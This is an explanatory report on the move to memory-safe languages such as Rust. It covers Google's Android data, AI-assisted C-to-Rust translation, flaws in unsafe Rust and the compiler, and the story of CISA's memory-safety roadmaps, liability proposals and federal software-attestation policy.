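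Google had no control version of Android in which developers kept writing new code in C++. It was also improving the safety of its existing C and C++ code, and it acknowledged that this work may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. Still, the decline occurred in a large product over several years and followed the pattern that the model predicts. It is strong evidence that a company can reduce memory-safety flaws without a general rewrite, though perhaps weaker evidence about how quickly a company with less money and expertise could do so.

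Vander Stoep also compared the effort of writing Rust and C++. Among Google's Android developers, Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. For medium and large changes, developers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Many of the same engineers work in both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain all of this. But the developers did not assign tasks to languages at random, and if Rust got more of the new projects and C++ more of the difficult old ones, the comparison would overstate Rust's advantage.

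Google has replaced some old code with Rust, including the Chromium components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts. These components handle data from any website, so replacing them fits ONCD's advice to start with the riskiest ones.

### Machine translation from C to Rust

Automatic translation could make rewriting much cheaper. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). It aims to combine program analysis with large language models to produce Rust code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's.

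The quality requirement matters because a literal translation is of little use. A C function might receive a pointer and a number, with no indication in the code that the number is the length of a block of memory, or of which part of the program should free that block. A simple translator can reproduce the pointer operations inside Rust's `unsafe` blocks, but the program's old flaws remain. To produce safe Rust, the translator must work out what the C programmer intended, often from code elsewhere in the program.

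Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. The team tested the result with differential fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the same odd inputs to both versions and looks for differences, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The Rust version stayed compatible and ran about as fast, but the translation still needed human oversight.

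This method suits an image library because the outputs for a given file are easy to compare. An operating-system driver would be harder, since its behaviour depends on hardware and timing. Differential fuzzing also cannot reveal differences on inputs that the tool never tried. Some differences are improvements, for example where the C version reads past the end of a block and the Rust version stops, so someone has to decide which differences are errors. Boneh's wand does not quite exist yet, but translation is no longer the main obstacle for a small library with good tests.

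### Unsafe code in safe languages

Some critics say that Rust isn't memory-safe at all, because programmers can switch off some of its protections inside `unsafe` blocks, a view Sarnacki attributes to the creator of Fil-C. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* reports that most uses of `unsafe` in the public library of Rust packages are calls into code written in other languages, such as C or C++.

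In 2025, Android nearly shipped a flaw of this kind in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust image library whose unsafe code could write past the end of a block of memory. Google found the flaw before any public release. Android's default memory allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because it surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, so an overflow causes a crash.

This was the only potential memory-safety vulnerability that Google had found in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million. Some 200,000 lines of Android's Rust, or 4 percent, are unsafe Rust. If those lines had vulnerabilities at the C and C++ rate, they would contain about 200.

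A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But the gap is so large that these problems hardly affect the conclusion. Even if Google had found only one in a hundred of the flaws in its Rust code, that code would have 20 flaws per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

A flaw in Rust's standard library is a bigger worry, because almost every Rust program depends on it. In November 2026 researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs there, which they had found with an AI scanning system called Hyenas. Some of them let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behaviour. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, groups the causes into three patterns of misplaced trust by the library's unsafe code. The examples here are simplified illustrations:

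- **Trusting code not to panic.** A panic is Rust's orderly stop after an error, during which the program cleans up its data. Suppose unsafe code has copied an item out of a list but not yet updated the list, and then calls a function that panics. The clean-up may free the same item twice.
- **Trusting user-provided implementations.** The library might ask a programmer's own data type how many items it will supply, and allocate space for ten. If the type then supplies eleven and the library doesn't check, the last one goes past the end of the block.
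- **Trusting the underlying system.** The library might ask the operating system to fill a buffer and accept the length it reports. If the reported length is larger than the buffer, later code may read too far.

Bae concludes that the first two patterns remain difficult even though Rust experts know them well, and that the search tools can now find bugs at the boundary with the system. He thinks Rust's standard is hard to meet but worth keeping.

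That standard is also stricter than the one for C. In Rust, a library is at fault if any safe program can cause a memory error through it, even if no real program does. In C, the same misuse would usually count as the caller's mistake. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns that people who compare CVE counts for the two languages often miss this difference.

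The compiler can also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) described several ways of using language models to find errors that ordinary tools miss. In one, the model tries to prove a program correct and looks for a bug wherever the proof fails. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when this method was applied to Rust's safety guarantee, the model produced a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory. The program borrows an element of an array but discards the array's contents while computing which element to borrow. The compiler should reject this but had accepted it since 2019.

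Few programmers would write such code by accident, and Anthropic classed its Rust findings as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. But Rust's guarantee depends on its compiler and standard library being correct. Proof may help here too. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a public contest that the foundation and Amazon's cloud business launched in November 2024 to formally verify the standard library.

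### Flaws that have nothing to do with memory

Log4Shell involved no memory error, so no bounds check or garbage collector would have stopped it. The flaw was in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events, including details such as the username entered on a login page. Log4j treated certain text in those records as an instruction to look something up on another computer. An attacker could enter such text as a username and direct Log4j to their own server. Log4j would contact the server and, in many configurations, load and run the attacker's code.

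Rust programs have similar problems. An audit of Rust versions of standard Unix commands found that the largest group of bugs involved file paths, according to corrode, a Rust consultancy. A program might check that a path leads to a harmless file and then open it. In between, an attacker can replace the file with a link to something sensitive. Because of such bugs, Ubuntu 26.04, a version of Linux, kept the older C commands for copying, moving and deleting files. *Does Safe == Secure?* (2025) examined 135 security advisories about vulnerabilities in safe Rust and identified logic flaws, such as poor input checking, as one of four main risks.

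ONCD conceded the point and used it as part of its case for formal methods. Stroustrup had gone further in 2022, counting about a dozen other ways a language could let a program violate safety or security. He also objected to governments using "safe" to mean only memory-safe.

There are still good reasons to start with memory safety. Google reports that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others, easier to reach remotely and more likely to attract attackers. Unlike most flaws, they can also mostly be ruled out by a compiler that has no information about the program's purpose. A compiler can't rule out a flaw that lets a login page make a server download code, for example, unless someone has specified that this should never happen.

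AI tools have begun to find logic bugs without being told what rules the code should obey, but they do better when given the rules. Anthropic's researchers tested their methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Faisal reports that a model reviewing the code found 11, and a model attempting proofs found eight. When the researchers supplied the rules, the proof method found all 21.

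## How does the report relate to CISA's work, and what became of the roadmaps?

ONCD argued for memory-safe languages but left most of the planning to the companies. It cited instructions for this planning from CISA, which ran the government's secure-by-design programme. CISA had published them as *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* in December 2023, jointly with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. A memory-safety roadmap is a manufacturer's published plan, with dates, for removing memory-safety vulnerabilities from its products. CISA had suggested such roadmaps in an earlier blog post as a way for companies to show that they were serious.

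The agencies wanted companies to eliminate these flaws because decades of milder measures had not worked. They reviewed a dozen of these measures and found that each had limits. For example, attackers used to send a program machine code disguised as data and trick the processor into running it. Vendors responded by marking the areas that hold data as non-executable, so attackers learned to string together fragments of the program's own code. Vendors then began loading programs at random addresses, which makes the fragments hard to find, but attackers can often get a program to leak its addresses. The agencies still recommended these defences for code that has to stay in C or C++.

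They also cited a figure from Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about before the maker has a patch. In 2021, 67 percent of zero-days were memory-safety flaws. This figure is better evidence about attacks than Microsoft's 70 percent, which is a share of patched flaws.

### What goes into a roadmap

The agencies listed six elements. The table shows how an imaginary company, Fenwick Networks, might fill them in. Fenwick makes office routers that run on 1.2 million lines of its own C code and 800,000 lines of open-source C libraries.

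| Element | What the agencies want | What Fenwick might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Phases, with dates and outcomes | Steps such as comparing languages, running a pilot, finding the most dangerous code and rewriting it | Choose a language by March 2026, ship a pilot by September, rank all C components by risk by December, replace the remote-login code by the end of 2027 |
| Date for new systems | The date after which the company writes new code only in a memory-safe language | 1 January 2027 |
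| Training and integration | Time for developers to learn the language, its debugging and its build tools | Three weeks of training for each of 40 developers |
| External dependencies | A plan for libraries in C and C++ that come from elsewhere | Replace the two libraries that handle data from the internet, isolate the other nine |
| Transparency | Regular updates, perhaps quarterly or twice a year | A report every January and July, including setbacks |
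| CVE support | The type of weakness for every CVE, promptly | The type of weakness in every CVE from the day it appears |

The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business executive to sign the roadmap, because they saw memory safety as a problem of business strategy. Fenwick's developers can't approve three weeks of training for themselves or delay a product to rewrite its login code.

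The second element probably matters most, because Google found that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. But it is ambiguous, since the agencies' heading refers to new systems while their explanation refers first to new code and then to new projects. Fenwick might start a new product line every five years while adding 100,000 lines a year to its existing router software. If its promise covers only new systems, Fenwick can keep it and still write nearly all its code in C. Android's improvement came from new code inside an existing product, which such a promise would not cover.

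CISA's advice on the order of work differs a little from ONCD's. ONCD suggested rewriting the riskiest components first. CISA and its partners suggested starting with new, small and less risky projects, and moving to security-critical code once the team has the expertise. Fenwick could practise on the code that sets the router's clock before rewriting the remote login, which anyone on the internet can reach. The agencies advised running the old and new versions of a component in parallel and comparing their results. For large systems, they suggested sending a small share of the work to the new version and increasing that share in steps until the new version can replace the old one.

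Where a company can't replace an old program, the agencies recommended a wrapper, a program in a memory-safe language that checks all outside input before passing it on. In the Heartbleed case, a wrapper could have compared the claimed length of 60,000 with the 24 bytes that had arrived and dropped the request. But whoever writes the wrapper has to know which limits the old code depends on, and OpenSSL's programmers had overlooked this one.

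Training may also be slower than planned in a roadmap. The agencies thought many, perhaps most, computer science degrees don't teach the dangers of memory-unsafe languages in depth. Employers with large C and C++ codebases want graduates who can work on them, and few professors have time to rewrite their courses.

The last element helps researchers more than it helps Fenwick. Figures such as Microsoft's 70 percent are possible only if someone has recorded what kind of error caused each vulnerability, and the agencies complained that some notable vendors did not do this well.

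### From a suggestion to a deadline

In May 2024 CISA introduced a secure-by-design pledge for software makers. Hundreds of companies signed it, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its goals cover multi-factor authentication, default passwords, security patches, CVE records, vulnerability reporting, evidence of intrusions and the reduction of whole classes of vulnerability. The last goal applies to both memory safety and injection flaws, so a company could sign the pledge and work on injection flaws without changing its C code.

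CISA was more specific that October, when it and the FBI published *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), a list of practices they considered exceptionally risky, particularly in software for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The first was starting a new product line in a memory-unsafe language when a memory-safe one was readily available. For existing products in unsafe languages, the agencies called it dangerous not to have published a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. They listed ONCD's report among the resources for this item.

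But the agencies asked for less than CISA had in 2023. The earlier guidance called on companies to eventually eliminate memory-unsafe code from their products, while the 2024 document required a roadmap to cover only "priority code components", such as code that faces the network or performs cryptography. Fenwick would have to deal with its remote login but could leave the code for the router's status lights in C forever. This concession seems sensible, because an attacker can do far more with the login.

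Products did not need a roadmap if their makers had announced that support would end before 1 January 2030. It makes little sense to plan a rewrite of a router that its maker will stop supporting in 2028. Makers could also avoid writing a roadmap by announcing an end date, although customers would then at least know when to replace the product.

CISA received 78 public comments and issued a second version on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) kept the exemption and, in effect, the deadline, which became "by the end of 2025". There were two changes of substance on memory safety:

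- In 2024 the agencies had accepted either a memory-safe language or protective hardware as a way of preventing these flaws. Now they recommended memory-safe languages for all new product lines and treated hardware and compiler protections as short-term help for older code.
- They acknowledged that changing languages takes significant time and money, and said that a company might begin with new components and rewrite high-risk parts over time.

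CISA continued to work on memory safety under Trump. In June 2025 it published another guide with the NSA, on practical ways to overcome the difficulties of adopting memory-safe languages. CISA (2025) encouraged universities, government and industry to support these languages, and referred readers to the 2023 roadmap guidance.

### What happened on the deadline

The 1 January 2026 deadline for roadmaps had no legal force. CISA and the FBI wrote in both versions of their guidance that it was non-binding, and they set no penalty for missing the date. They also did not ask makers to submit their roadmaps, so anyone counting them would have to search each maker's website, and a suitable plan might not have "roadmap" in its title. It is unclear how many companies met the deadline.

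Some companies have published parts of what CISA wanted. Google's articles about Android come close to CISA's idea of transparency, since they report a near miss as well as yearly counts of flaws. The articles report results, while a roadmap would contain promises, but five years of falling numbers are probably worth more to a customer than a plan. HPE made a promise when it endorsed ONCD's report, but gave no date.

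Companies also have a reason to keep their plans private. A software maker that publishes dates and misses them embarrasses itself and may give customers evidence to use in a lawsuit. As long as customers don't ask for roadmaps, it loses little by publishing nothing.

Even a customer who does ask may find it hard to tell when a roadmap is complete. It is unclear whether a product counts as memory-safe if 4 percent of its Rust is `unsafe`, or if it consists of C++ on a CHERI processor. CISA changed its own position on hardware between October 2024 and January 2025. The proposal to standardise memory safety, published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025, would help. With an agreed definition, Fenwick could promise to reach a named level of memory safety by 2028.

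### The liability idea

Three lawyers at Sidley Austin thought ONCD's report might eventually have legal force. In *3 Cybersecurity Takeaways From White House Tech Report*, Raul, McInerney and Tirumala (2024) saw it as groundwork for making software companies liable for insecure products. They wrote for readers whose companies might be sued.

Raul and colleagues reasoned from ONCD's two main requests. If the government came to expect memory-safe languages as standard, a liability law could treat failure to use one as evidence of carelessness. The lawyers asked whether such a law would treat old products differently from new ones, which is an important question for any company with millions of lines of C. If researchers also found a good metric for software security, the law could use scores to give makers above one threshold some immunity and makers below a lower threshold some liability.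 They acknowledged that ONCD had not proposed this explicitly, but called it the next logical step.

ONCD was working on liability separately. On 27 March 2024, the day after the lawyers' article appeared, it brought law professors and think-tank experts to the White House to discuss possible rules. According to ONCD (2024), they discussed a standard of care, meaning the level of caution the law would expect of a software maker; a safe harbour, which would protect makers with very strong security practices from liability; and limits on the disclaimers that software licences routinely contain.

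Suppose attackers use a buffer overflow in a Fenwick router to break into a dentist's network and steal patient records. Fenwick's licence probably disclaims responsibility for such losses. If the law limited such disclaimers, the dentist could sue, and a court would consider whether Fenwick had met the standard of care. The safe harbour might protect Fenwick if it had written the router's new code in Rust and was keeping to its published roadmap, so the roadmap would be worth money to the company.

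ONCD's next step was to consult industry. Liability was still under discussion in January 2025. Livesay (2025) reported in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* that stakeholders saw the guide as a possible starting point for a liability regime.

The Trump administration published its own cyber strategy in March 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that it departs from the 2023 strategy's aim of shifting liability towards software developers. The new strategy promises to "address liability" straight after promising to reduce the burden of compliance on business, in a sentence that Cybersecurity Dive quotes in full. The phrase therefore more likely means protecting firms from liability than imposing it on them.

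Whoever was president, a law could not set thresholds for security scores without a metric of the kind ONCD wanted. A rule about languages would be easier to apply, because anyone with access to the source code can see what language it is in.

### The government as a customer

The government can also influence software makers by refusing to buy from them, which doesn't require a liability law. The Biden administration had begun to do so. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, told agencies to collect a form from their software suppliers attesting that they followed certain secure development practices. The supplier's chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, had to sign it.

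The form was a weak tool for memory safety. Raul and colleagues give examples of what it covered, such as building software in a secure environment and using automated tools to look for vulnerabilities, and none of these concerns the choice of programming language. Fenwick could have signed it truthfully and still written C. But the form did establish that suppliers were accountable for how they wrote their software, and a later version could have included questions about roadmaps.

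The Trump administration dismantled the requirement in stages. President Biden had ordered tougher rules on 16 January 2025, in his last week in office, and Trump removed parts of that order in June (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). The removed parts included the plan for CISA to verify suppliers' attestations, according to Friedman's *Trump cyber EO cuts self-attestation requirements as work begins at NIST* (2025). The administration also withdrew an instruction to write the form into the federal procurement rules, and many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form altogether, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

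On 23 January 2026, three weeks after the date CISA had set for roadmaps, OMB rescinded the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. It may still use the form, and it may require suppliers to list their products' software components on request.

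Vought has a point about paperwork, since signing a form doesn't remove a buffer overflow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, describes similar opposition to "costly" checklists in the March strategy. But a single form for the whole government saved work. Fenwick may now get different questions from every agency it sells to, and an agency with a small security staff may not ask any. The memo doesn't stop an agency from requiring a memory-safety roadmap in its contracts, but the agency would have to think of this itself.

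Trump's June 2025 order kept one part of the old system by telling NIST to update its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices that CISA and the FBI cite in their advice on memory safety. NIST had to publish a preliminary version by 1 December 2025 and a final one within 120 days of that. The order called for practices on the security of the software itself as well as on its development and delivery, but it did not mention memory safety.

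### New people, and a different emphasis

Neither of the offices behind the memory-safety campaign has settled leadership. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was stepping down. According to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026), he had led ONCD since August 2025 and lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

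A permanent successor needs the approval of the Senate, which Democrats will control from January. Trump's choice to run CISA, Michael LoSapio, may also have trouble winning confirmation. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reports that hours before the news about Cairncross, LoSapio jeopardized his nomination by refusing to answer questions about who won the 2020 presidential election. Two senators, one from each party, said they would place holds on the nomination.

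Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's secure-by-design work, now campaign from outside the government. On 9 November 2026 they launched a nonprofit called the Software Safety Institute. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) sets out plans to measure the state of software security, change software makers' incentives and raise the public's expectations. Their first large project is an audio documentary about why memory-safety flaws have lasted so long. They released the first episode on the 30th anniversary of "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a famous guide to exploiting buffer overflows. They have also urged NIST to hold software makers responsible for the quality of vulnerability records, much as the sixth element of a roadmap would.

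Zabierek and Lord object to the usual response to AI tools that find flaws, which is to tell customers to install updates faster and use AI in their own defence. They don't think this advice is wrong, but they complain that it makes customers work ever harder to deal with defects they didn't create, and that customers can't keep up. They point out that the flaws AI is finding have been in products for years and belong to classes that were already common 20 years ago.

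The government's Gold Eagle programme, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, belongs mostly to the patching approach. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the official promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because an organisation with hundreds of patches waiting can't install them all at once.

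Google's decay model gives a rough idea of the effect of faster patching. The imaginary C++ company in the earlier calculation had about 3,030 memory-safety flaws at any time. Suppose AI tools halve a flaw's average lifetime, from 2.5 years to 1.25, and customers install every fix at once, which is a generous assumption. The total falls to about 1,840 after five years and then levels off at about 1,820, because new code adds another 1,000 flaws each year. If the average lifetime stays at 2.5 years but the company writes all its new code in a memory-safe language, about 410 flaws remain after five years. With both faster patching and memory-safe new code, about 55 remain.
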